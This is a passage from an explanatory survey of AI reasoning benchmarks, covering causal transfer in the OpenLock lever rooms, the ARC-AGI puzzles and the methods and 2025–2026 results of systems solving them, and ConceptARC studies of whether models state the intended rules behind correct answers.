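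If anything, the human average slightly overstates how well people did, because Edmonds and colleagues had dropped fifteen students who failed to finish any room. But people had to read the levers off a screen, while the models received text. When Xiang and colleagues added pictures to the text, GPT-5.2's average rose from 15.77 attempts to 24.10, and with pictures alone it reached 27.55. Claude did about as well when pictures were added, but much worse with pictures alone. Gemini still solved every room and needed only slightly more attempts. So the models' lead over people applies to the text version, which Xiang and colleagues also used to test transfer.

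### Taking the solutions to a new room

For the transfer test, they added the three solutions from an earlier room with the same structure to the prompt. Each solution was a one-line instruction, such as to push the lower-left lever, then the upper-left lever, then try the door. The levers in the new room were in different places. Each model again had 30 runs per structure. The table shows the average number of attempts to find all three solutions. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the earlier room made no difference.

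| Player | Without an earlier room | With an earlier room | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33.0% | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | +10.5% | 0.266 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.74 | 12.92 | −17.9% | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19.3% | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10.5% | 0.089 |

Only people and Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount. Claude's percentage gain was nearly as large as Gemini's, but its results varied so much between runs that it needed to save more than three attempts to reach significance, and it saved 2.8. The test therefore can't rule out modest transfer in Claude or DeepSeek, though GPT-5.2 showed no sign of it.

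The main result is that no model found its first solution significantly sooner with the list than without it. People who had practised found theirs in 4.99 attempts on average, compared with 8.97 for people who had not. With the list, Gemini found its second solution in 1.13 attempts instead of 3.30, and DeepSeek in 5.57 instead of 7.52. GPT-5.2 and Claude made no significant saving on the second solution either, so "delayed transfer" describes two of the four models.

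Xiang and colleagues argue that people immediately apply their abstract understanding of the structure to a new room, while a model has to find one solution there before the earlier ones become useful. They call this step environmental grounding and describe the need for it as a "fundamental limitation" of current language models that more data or larger models would not remove. They concede that ordinary learning from the prompt, as results accumulate during the game, could explain part of the delay.

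### Does the delay show a fundamental limit?

Knowing the structure doesn't help much before the first solution, because a player may know that one lever enables three others and still not know which lever it is. Once the player has opened the door with A and B, they can use the structure to find the other solutions by keeping A and changing the other lever. Gemini came close to doing this, needing 1.13 attempts for the second solution when the minimum is one.

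Gemini's results without the list suggest the same thing. It needed 4.75 attempts for the first solution, 3.30 for the second and about one for the third, for a total of 9.08. It had apparently worked out the pattern after two solutions, and after just one with the list. If the first solution still took 4.75 attempts, the lowest possible total was 6.75, a saving of 2.33 attempts. Gemini's total with the list was 7.33, a saving of 1.75.

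People probably needed fewer attempts to find the first solution because they had learned which colour of lever to try. In the 2018 rooms the working levers were always grey and the others always white. Nobody told the students this, but they had six practice rooms in which to notice it. The seven levers make 42 ordered pairs, and the four grey ones make 12. Three pairs open the door, all of them grey. A player trying new pairs at random would need nearly 11 attempts on average to find a working pair among the 42, and just over three among the 12. This calculation is crude, because real players also learn from levers that don't move, but colour alone could easily account for the human drop from 8.97 attempts to 4.99. The solutions given to the models named the levers' positions but not their colours.

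Edmonds, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposing Human Causal Learning*, counted the attempts people needed to find each solution in the simpler rooms. The number needed for the first solution fell sharply after one room and kept falling in later ones, while the number for the second fell significantly only after the first room. They attribute the improvement to two kinds of learning, one about which levers matter and one about the structure. The supplement to *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2020) tests this idea on a simulated player by switching off its ability to learn structures. The player did worse overall but still improved from room to room in much the same way. However, it no longer benefited from having practised the right structure instead of the wrong one.

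People did have that advantage in 2018, so they must have learned more than the colours. But Edmonds and colleagues counted attempts for the whole room, so their comparison doesn't show whether knowing the structure helped before the first solution or only after it. Xiang and colleagues could have checked this for the models by giving some of them solutions from a room with the other structure, but they only tested transfer between rooms with the same structure.

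Another difference is that people had played six earlier rooms, while the models read three lines about one. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) show in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* how much this can matter for people. They asked adults to work out which objects switched on a machine. When the machine needed two objects at once, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests and saw the same results. A fair comparison would let the models play the earlier room, or have people read those three lines. The models did have an easier task in one respect, because their earlier room had exactly the same structure as the new one, while people had to extend a three-lever structure to four levers.

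Xiang and colleagues also argue that the models differ in kind from people because GPT-5.2 and Gemini did better with a common cause and Claude solved more rooms with a common effect, while people, they report, showed no such asymmetry. They infer that the models rely on habits learned from training text. Yet the 2018 students did find common-effect rooms harder, and the difference was significant by their fifth room and again in the room after practice. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the puzzle itself explains this. With a common cause, a wrong lever doesn't move, so the player learns of the mistake at once. With a common effect, the player can push two levers that both move and still face a locked door. Any solver might find that harder, so GPT-5.2's and Gemini's preference is weak evidence about how they represent causes. Claude's preference was not significant when measured in attempts.

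*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence for Xiang and colleagues' pessimism, from a test in which the models played the earlier games themselves. Each model played ten games in a row, guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 and learning after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. The target was always one of the same three numbers, such as 592, 781 and 926. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a slightly newer model than the one in the lever rooms, began its ninth game by halving the range, as it had begun its first. The prompt didn't mention a pattern, so the model was in the same position as Gick and Holyoak's students who received no hint.

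Hints didn't reliably fix this. In a version where the numbers came from a narrow band, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the nine earlier answers had all fallen between 1461 and 2278, but still guessed 5365 first. In some games the models did worse when the prompt spelled out the whole pattern than when it described the pattern more vaguely, because they followed the pattern at the expense of the game's rules. These failures are harder to excuse than those in the lever rooms, because the model had gathered the evidence itself and could have used it on its first guess.

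Training can reduce the problem, however. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for its total score over ten related games. In number guessing, the trained model scored 75% higher on the last game than on the first. The untrained model's score fell by 18%, and a version trained on single games also got worse. When the team trained the model on three kinds of game and tested it on a fourth, it beat the untrained model by 14% on average. That gain is modest and some of it may be general skill at games, but it is still some evidence that language models can learn to carry a structure forward.

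The four models tested in the lever rooms all date from 2025, and no one seems to have rerun the experiment with newer ones. The closest recent design is *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which has 20 text games with hidden rules. Some of the rules are deliberately absurd, and in one game stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Ten of the games keep the same rule from one episode to the next but change the visible situation, as OpenLock does with its rooms. Newer models have also become far better at games whose levels share rules. In *Schema* (2026), Claude Fable 5, using a specialised harness, finished all 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games it was tested on in fewer moves than the human baseline.

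## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: inferring a rule from a few grids

The ARC-AGI-3 games grew out of a collection of static puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published it in 2019. It was later renamed ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other benchmarks, and the original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection in the same format, followed in early 2025. In both, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid.

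Chollet also proposed a definition of general intelligence in 2019. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) restate it in *ARC Prize 2025*, a generally intelligent system can acquire new skills efficiently and solve novel problems that nobody designed or trained it for. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. A chess program may beat everyone because it practised on millions of games, yet learn less efficiently than a person who plays decently after a week. A test of intelligence in this sense has to control what solvers know and practise beforehand.

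Every ARC task follows its own logic, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The tasks assume only what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, such as the idea that the world consists of separate objects, basic topology (whether one thing encloses another, for instance) and simple arithmetic with whole numbers. Children typically have this knowledge before they are four. Solving the tasks takes no language or facts about the world, and the public training tasks cover all the core knowledge that the hidden ones require.

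### A puzzle with two rules

An ARC task has at least two example pairs, typically three, each made up of an input grid and the output grid that the rule produces from it. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets one or more test inputs and must produce the output for each. A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. In this small made-up task, 0 is an empty cell and 3 is a green one.

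```
Example 1                Example 2                Test
input       output       input       output       input
3 3 0 0 0   3 3 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0    3 0 0 0 0
3 0 0 0 3   3 0 0 0 0    3 3 0 3 0   3 3 0 0 0    0 0 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0    3 3 0 3 0   3 3 0 0 0    0 0 3 3 0
```

Each input has two green shapes, and one disappears in the output. In the first example, a three-cell shape stays and a single cell disappears. In the second, a four-cell square stays and a two-cell bar disappears. The larger shape is on the left both times, so the rule could be to keep the larger shape or to keep the shape on the left. The test input has its larger shape on the right, so the two rules give different answers.

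```
Keep the larger shape    Keep the shape on the left
0 0 0 0 0                3 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 3 0                0 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 3 0                0 0 0 0 0
```

A cruder rule, which empties the two right-hand columns, also fits both examples, but it would cut the square in the test input in half.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* allows two answers for each test input and gives credit if either one matches the correct grid exactly. One wrong cell in a grid of 900 makes an answer wrong. A solver who noticed both plausible rules could submit an answer for each and get credit, while one who noticed only the shape on the left would fail.

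A designer can remove the ambiguity by adding a third example in which the larger shape is on the right. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, automated this kind of check when they generated practice puzzles for a contest entry. They accepted a puzzle only if similar competing rules failed on at least two of its six pairs, and only if 12 shortcuts, such as copying the output of an example, all failed to solve it. Still, nobody can rule out every competing rule. If the test input above had its larger shape on the left, both rules would produce the right grid, so you can't tell from a correct answer whether the solver found the intended rule. ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, gives researchers a better way to check this.

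In ARC, the example pairs are the source and the test input is the target. The solver sees both together and doesn't have to recall the source, so the hard part is usually deriving a general rule from the examples and applying it correctly. The test input has no right answer without the examples, so a solver who hasn't seen the task before is very unlikely to succeed without using them. ARC therefore doesn't need a control group like Gick and Holyoak's students who weren't given a story.

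ARC scores each task separately, so it does not test whether a solver carries a rule from one task to the next. A solver that forgot each task after finishing it would lose no points. Solvers can still benefit from earlier tasks. The programmer Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A system trained on those puzzles has already seen the concepts it needs for a new task, but its score doesn't show how much that helped.

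### Public and hidden tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the benchmark, runs a yearly contest, and keeps some of the tasks hidden. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on a program for solving ARC puzzles, describes the four sets in ARC-AGI-2.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Training |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
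| Semi-private | 120 | Companies whose models receive them over the internet | Scores of commercial models, and standings during a contest |
| Private | 120 | Only the foundation | Final contest ranking |

ARC-AGI-1 has had the same division since 2024, with 100 semi-private and 100 private tasks. Commercial models run on their makers' computers, so the foundation has to send the semi-private tasks to those companies. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that this creates some risk of a leak. The private tasks carry less risk because contestants submit their programs, which run without an internet connection.

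The foundation describes ARC tasks as easy for people and hard for AI. Two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation gave each task to between two and ten members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Untrained people can therefore solve every task, though one person may not be able to solve them all. The average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

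### Searching for a program

The leading entries in the first big ARC contest, in 2020, were mostly program searches, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). A program search starts with a list of simple operations on grids, such as finding the connected shapes, measuring them, picking the one with the most cells, rotating it or changing its colour. The computer combines these operations into programs, runs each program on the example inputs and keeps those that produce the example outputs. It then runs one of the surviving programs on the test input. In the puzzle above, "find the shapes, pick the largest, redraw it" would survive, and so would the same program with "leftmost" in place of "largest".

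This approach is limited because the number of possible programs grows so fast. For example, Nguyen and Trinh wrote practice puzzles in a small language. In its first version, a program picks the shape with the highest or lowest value on one of 25 measures, changes it in one of 48 ways, and draws the result in one of 27 ways. With two definitions of when cells count as connected, this gives 129,600 programs. Adding one or two further operations raises the number to about 88 million.

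Language models narrowed the search, because a model that has seen the examples can propose likely programs. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the examples. A later system, SOAR, trained a model on records of its own searches and solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, according to the foundation's ARC Prize (2025) results post. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that two people spent about three months extending SOAR to the harder ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, equivalent to two tasks out of 120.

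Search without a neural network can still solve some ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a system Case and Danger built in 2026 that looks for the program that describes a puzzle's examples most compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the top three contest scores of 2025, but those came from the private set. They also combined AlexNot with the 2025 winner's model and scored 31.53% in the contest standings. The winner's released model alone averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, and identical runs varied by about two points either way, so AlexNot's contribution may be small.

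### Training on the puzzle itself

The winners of the 2024 and 2025 ARC contests used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples given with each puzzle before solving it. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1.

1. They trained a language model on many puzzles until it could write output grids as text.
2. For each new puzzle, the system trained the model again, briefly, on that puzzle's examples.
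3. The model generated candidate answers cell by cell, and the system abandoned a partial grid once the model gave it too low a probability.
4. The system showed the model the puzzle in rotated and mirrored versions and chose the answer that the model found likeliest across all of them.

Two or three examples are very little to train on, so systems of this kind create more from them. Akyürek and colleagues made practice questions by hiding the output of one example and having the model predict it from the others. Mirroring the grids or swapping the colours yields more questions with the same structure. In effect, this trains the model to ignore the kind of surface changes that testers use to test models. The fourth step applies the same idea to the answers, since a guess that depends on an accidental feature of the layout tends to become less probable when the layout changes.

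The 2025 contest was the first on ARC-AGI-2. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA won with 24.03% on the private set. Their system, NVARC, followed the ARChitects' design with a model of at most four billion parameters and 3.26 million training examples, many from synthetic puzzles. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had switched to a model that fills in all the blank cells of an answer instead of writing them in order, and that repeatedly feeds its own guess back in to improve it.

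### Reasoning models and refinement loops

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with far more computing. It called the result a breakthrough. Because o3 is a reasoning model, it could do in its written working roughly what a program search does with code. It could propose a rule, test it on the examples, and propose another if the first didn't fit. Chollet and colleagues therefore regard a chain of working as a program in ordinary language. They quote an example in which a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, rechecks the boxes in a puzzle because its solution may not meet one of the constraints.

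A model does not always need long working to solve a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved the same ARC-AGI-1 task, but Pro wrote 96 tokens of working (a token is a word or part of a word) and Deep Think wrote 138,000.

In a refinement loop, the harness (the software around the model) prompts a model for a candidate rule, applies the rule to the example inputs, compares the results with the example outputs, and sends the best candidates back to the model for revision. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, the programmer Jeremy Berman explains that he used Python functions for ARC-AGI-1 because a computer can run hundreds of them and rank them by how many examples they get right. He found many ARC-AGI-2 rules too intricate to write neatly as code, so he had the model write instructions in English, which a second model call followed on the example grids.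 The company Poetiq's system has a model write a program for each task, runs the program, fixes the errors, and combines several independent attempts.

Two comparisons show what the loop adds to an unchanged model. The company Imbue (2026) ran its own loop on two models with the same prompts. The foundation checked Poetiq's result with Gemini 3 Pro. All scores are percentages on ARC-AGI-2.

| Model | Loop | Score without the loop | Score with the loop | Cost per task with the loop |
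|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Imbue | 12.1 | 34.0 | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Imbue | 34.0 | 61.4 | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq | 31 | 54 | $31 |

Both scores in each row come from the same model with the same training data, so familiarity with ARC cannot by itself explain the gains. Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 a task without the loop. With the loop's extra tries, Poetiq scored 23 points higher but paid about 38 times as much per task.

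The loop can check a rule only against the examples. In the puzzle with the green shapes, "keep the larger" and "keep the one on the left" both fit every example, so there is no error for further revision to correct. Nguyen and Trinh point out that contest systems have the same problem, since a program that reproduces every example can still fail the test input, and that a solver therefore needs precise programs as well as many that pass.

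### Small networks trained from scratch

Some solvers are built without a language model, so they lack the knowledge that one learns from internet text. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which has only seven million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of numbers that hold its intermediate work. At each step it updates these numbers several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the numbers' current values, and then rewrites the draft. After up to 16 steps it submits the draft as its answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

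Vakde's small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, trained in an hour and a half on a single graphics card and reached almost the same scores, 44% and 7%. It trained on the training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles, but never saw the evaluation puzzles' test answers. It also learned a separate code for each puzzle, so that it could use what the puzzles had in common without confusing their rules. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treated the task as turning one picture into another. Its image model, which trained only on ARC data and then again on each new puzzle, scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1.

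CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a 76,000-parameter network that starts from random values for every puzzle and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. Any general knowledge of grids comes from the network's design. Training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that the rule that describes the examples most briefly is probably the right one. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but they are the clearest evidence that a solver can infer some ARC rules from the examples alone.

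### From 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for about a year, and then scores rose quickly. At the end of 2025, the highest score the foundation had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a task. The later commercial scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the score for the 2026 contest comes from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

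| Date of result | System | Score (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | NVARC | 24.03 | Contest winner, offline, private set |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | Commercial model |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54 | Commercial model with a loop |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2 | Commercial model |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0 | Commercial model |
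| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | Commercial model |
| December 2026 | Fields Model | 91.25 | Contest winner, offline, private set |

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was uneven across models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on the foundation's list since October 2026, scored 1.9%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 60.4% in July although it had reached 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models. Ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored 98.5% on it, which suggests that they fail the same one or two items.

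Contest entries work under much tighter limits than commercial models. Each has 12 hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 240 hidden tasks, the semi-private and private sets together. The contest budget is $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can write about 62,000 tokens per test input in 12 hours, enough for one long attempt at each input but not for two.

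In their account of the 2026 contest, Qwen3.8-27B first scored 26.81% on the semi-private set under the time limit. The team then trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and rebuilt the procedure around it. The new procedure started a long first attempt at every input before any second attempt, cut off the model's reasoning at a fixed length, and had the model write a Python program to check each answer. The score rose to 44.03%, mostly because of the procedure. The foundation had measured 42.4% for the same model with no time limit, so the work mainly raised the timed score to about what the model could already achieve without a limit.

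Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.67% with a larger open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, after removing more than two fifths of its specialised sub-networks, which freed memory for more simultaneous attempts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% in the contest standings with the same model. Its agents write and test programs, and a refiner revises their answers.

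Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set. Faisal reports that three other teams also passed 85%, the target for the contest's bonus prize, and that every winning solution is open source and runs offline. In the same contest, a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% in the public standings, higher than the 2025 winner's private-set score with a pretrained language model.

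In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues predicted that higher accuracy on ARC mainly needed engineering, while solving the puzzles cheaply needed new scientific ideas. Eleven months later, four teams had achieved both within the contest's budget. The contestants' accounts suggest that this came more from better open models and extensive engineering than from a new idea. Frieder credits many complementary choices and no single component.

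### Do high scores show general intelligence?

The foundation had doubts about what the scores meant well before the 2026 contest. Chollet and colleagues argue that the performance of reasoning models is "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that a model does well only where its training data covered the general area. They also think that models now overfit to ARC, whether or not their makers intend it, because the public and hidden tasks are so alike that heavy training on the public ones also prepares a model for the hidden ones. This differs from the older sense of overfitting, which was memorising particular training examples.

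Their direct evidence is a line of Gemini 3 Deep Think's working that called a cell with the value 3 green and one with the value 6 magenta. Those are ARC's standard colours, but the foundation's prompt contained only rows of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently learned the format from its training data. This doesn't show that it had seen the hidden tasks, since the colour code appears in every public copy of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the familiarity helped. One way to find out would be to renumber the colours at random, which leaves a puzzle's structure unchanged.

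Scores on the public tasks deserve more suspicion. The Decoder reports that Poetiq found many of its system's underlying models did much worse on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 than on the public set. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026), which describes a refinement system that solved 87.8% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, warns that those tasks may have been in the model's training data and that the score may not carry over to hidden ones. The same warning applies to Imbue's 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

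The private-set result is the best evidence against the suspicion that models memorised solutions. Chen's program ran offline on tasks the foundation had never released, so it could not look up the answers, and its models could not have learned them in advance. It scored 91.25%, within five points of the best commercial score. If leaked questions explained most of the commercial models' success, Chen's program should trail them by much more. The foundation calibrated the two hidden sets to be about equally hard, but with 120 tasks in each, a gap of a few points means little.

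Hiding the test tasks does not rule out the broader overfitting that Chollet and colleagues describe, because the same organisation made the public and hidden tasks to the same pattern. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments offer some support for this view. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the NVARC model's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. Nguyen and Trinh also built nearly 96,000 synthetic tasks from 12,000 distinct rules, but no model trained on any of these did better than the one trained on the real tasks.

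The synthetic tasks had far more varied rules but looked less like ARC. The output grid had the same shape as the input in about 10% of their pairs, compared with about 70% in the public evaluation set. Familiarity with the habits of ARC's designers may therefore have helped more than practice with new rules. However, the gain was under three points, and the NVARC model had already trained on many synthetic puzzles, so adding more may have helped little.

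The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in its 2025 results post that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the way a model's is. This contrast is hard to defend, because people struggled with the Tower of Hanoi when monsters and globes replaced the familiar disks. ARC puzzles suit people partly because they assume knowledge of objects, shapes and counting that adults use every day. A model trained on grids has acquired similar knowledge in a different way, from far more data.

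The disagreement is about what should count as preparation. The private set gives strong evidence of within-task transfer, because systems now infer rules they have not seen before from two or three examples and apply them correctly to a new grid about nine times in ten. Chollet's 2019 definition is stricter because it concerns problems that nobody designed or trained the system for. The winning contest systems were built for ARC, and even the small networks trained from scratch, apart from CompressARC, first learned from ARC's public tasks.

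The foundation has responded by replacing the example pairs with games in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules and goals. The 2026 contest was the last official one on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, will use tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

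## ConceptARC: one concept across many puzzles

A solver can get one ARC puzzle right without grasping the concept behind it, because a different rule can produce the same output grid, as in the puzzle with two green shapes. Testing whether a solver grasps "larger" takes many puzzles in which size matters in different ways, so that a rule about position or colour fails on some of them.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) groups ARC-style puzzles by 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "extend to boundary". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape. In another, the solver keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical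 but only the left half if they differ. A shortcut might solve one puzzle about a concept but is unlikely to solve most of the ten.

The team made the puzzles easy for people. With three guesses per grid, people averaged more than 90% on 11 of the concepts and more than 80% on the other five. On "inside and outside", people scored 91%, the program that won the 2020 ARC contest 57%, and GPT-4, which read the grids as digits, 10%. Some of the people's wrong answers were near misses. One person copied an object to the right place but then deleted the original, which counts as a failure on "copy" even though the person plainly knew what copying was.

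Like ARC, ConceptARC scores each puzzle separately, so a high score across a group of puzzles on one concept shows that the model already had a version of that concept that works in varied settings.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the 480 test grids to three reasoning models from 2025. The models received each puzzle either as the usual rows of digits or as a picture, and had one attempt to return the output grid and the rule in words. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The human data came from the 2023 study, whose participants saw pictures and described their rule after each correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct grids, with the models at medium reasoning effort and people scored on their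 first guess.

| Solver | Text | Images | Text, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | – |

o3 did slightly better with text than people did with pictures. Claude scored 60.2%, or 72.5% counting correct grids in the wrong format, such as those with extra brackets around the rows.

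The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it captured the designer's idea, unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples. When four judges separately classified the same 192 rules, pairs of judges agreed 84.8% of the time on average, so the labels depend partly on the judge.

In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant wrote almost exactly that, and Claude gave an equivalent rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that coded their colour, and deleting the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary, so someone looking at the picture would be unlikely to think of this rule. The judges classed it as unintended because it happened to fit every example despite relying on those numbers. It gave the wrong answer on the test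 grid.

An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle the solver must output the middle colour of a row. Claude's rule was to take the values that appear least often and return the second smallest. In the row 1 4 7, the middle value and the second smallest are both 4. If the colours were numbered differently, so that the row read 7 1 4, the middle value would be 1 but Claude's rule would still return 4.

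Three test grids may not be enough to expose a shortcut. In one puzzle, which asks for the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it. Beger and colleagues note that this rule would also have solved the puzzle's other test grids.

### How accuracy misleads in text and in images

The next table shows, in percentages, which rules accompanied the correct grids in the runs with Python. Its last column gives the share of all 480 grids with an intended rule, including grids that were wrong. For text, that figure is calculated from the published shares.

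| Solver | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Of these: unintended rule | Of these: incorrect rule | Intended rule, all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 57.3 |
| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 57.5 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 23.5 |
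| Claude, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 14.4 |
| People, images | 73.0 | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 | unknown |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3's accuracy was 18 points higher than the rate at which it found the intended rule, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. Claude's accuracy was not higher than the rate at which it found the rule. It found the intended rule about as often as o3 did, but its accuracy was 20 points lower because it more often found the rule and then produced a wrong grid or one in the wrong format.

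The distinction matters because the unintended rules were less reliable on new grids. Based on the published shares, o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. More than half of its wrong grids in text came with such a rule.

The human figures are less certain. The table leaves out the 18.8% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were shortcuts or mistakes, people's share of intended rules would be 74%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because many of these people probably didn't bother to write a proper explanation. The 2023 study also didn't collect rules for wrong grids, so it is unknown how often people understood a puzzle but made a mistake drawing the answer.

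When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated how often all three models found the intended rule. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the grids but drew only 5.8% correctly. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, placed objects slightly off or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 because it let the model read the picture with image-processing software. *Humanity's First Exam* tested much newer models, and misread pictures caused most of the wrong answers there too.

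Some of this difficulty remains when the grids are given as text, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. In the "count" puzzles, the answer is often a single row or column, and o3 scored 80% to people's 61%. In "clean up", the solver has to reproduce nearly the whole grid without its stray cells, and o3 scored 47% to people's 89%.

People worked from pictures, so they couldn't use shortcuts based on digits. Nobody has checked whether they would use such shortcuts if given the text version. Beger and colleagues ran a small test of how much models depend on the digits, giving GPT-5.2 the public ARC evaluation tasks with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as ? and &. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, it scored 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23% to about 15%.

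They attribute the drop to overfitting to the usual digits. This fits Chollet and colleagues' suspicion that models have learned ARC's format, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would separate these explanations, because the model would still be reading digits.

### How far a stated rule reveals the method

A model may not have used the rule it states to produce its grid. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, and it did in more than 90% of cases in every setting they examined. When a grid is wrong in just the way an unintended rule predicts, a match with that rule is good evidence that the model used it. The evidence is weaker when the grid is right, because several rules can produce the same grid.

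The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule got the same label all three times on only about 55% of them. The model may have used a different rule each time, or it may have described the same method differently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this variability as a problem and adds that asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision.

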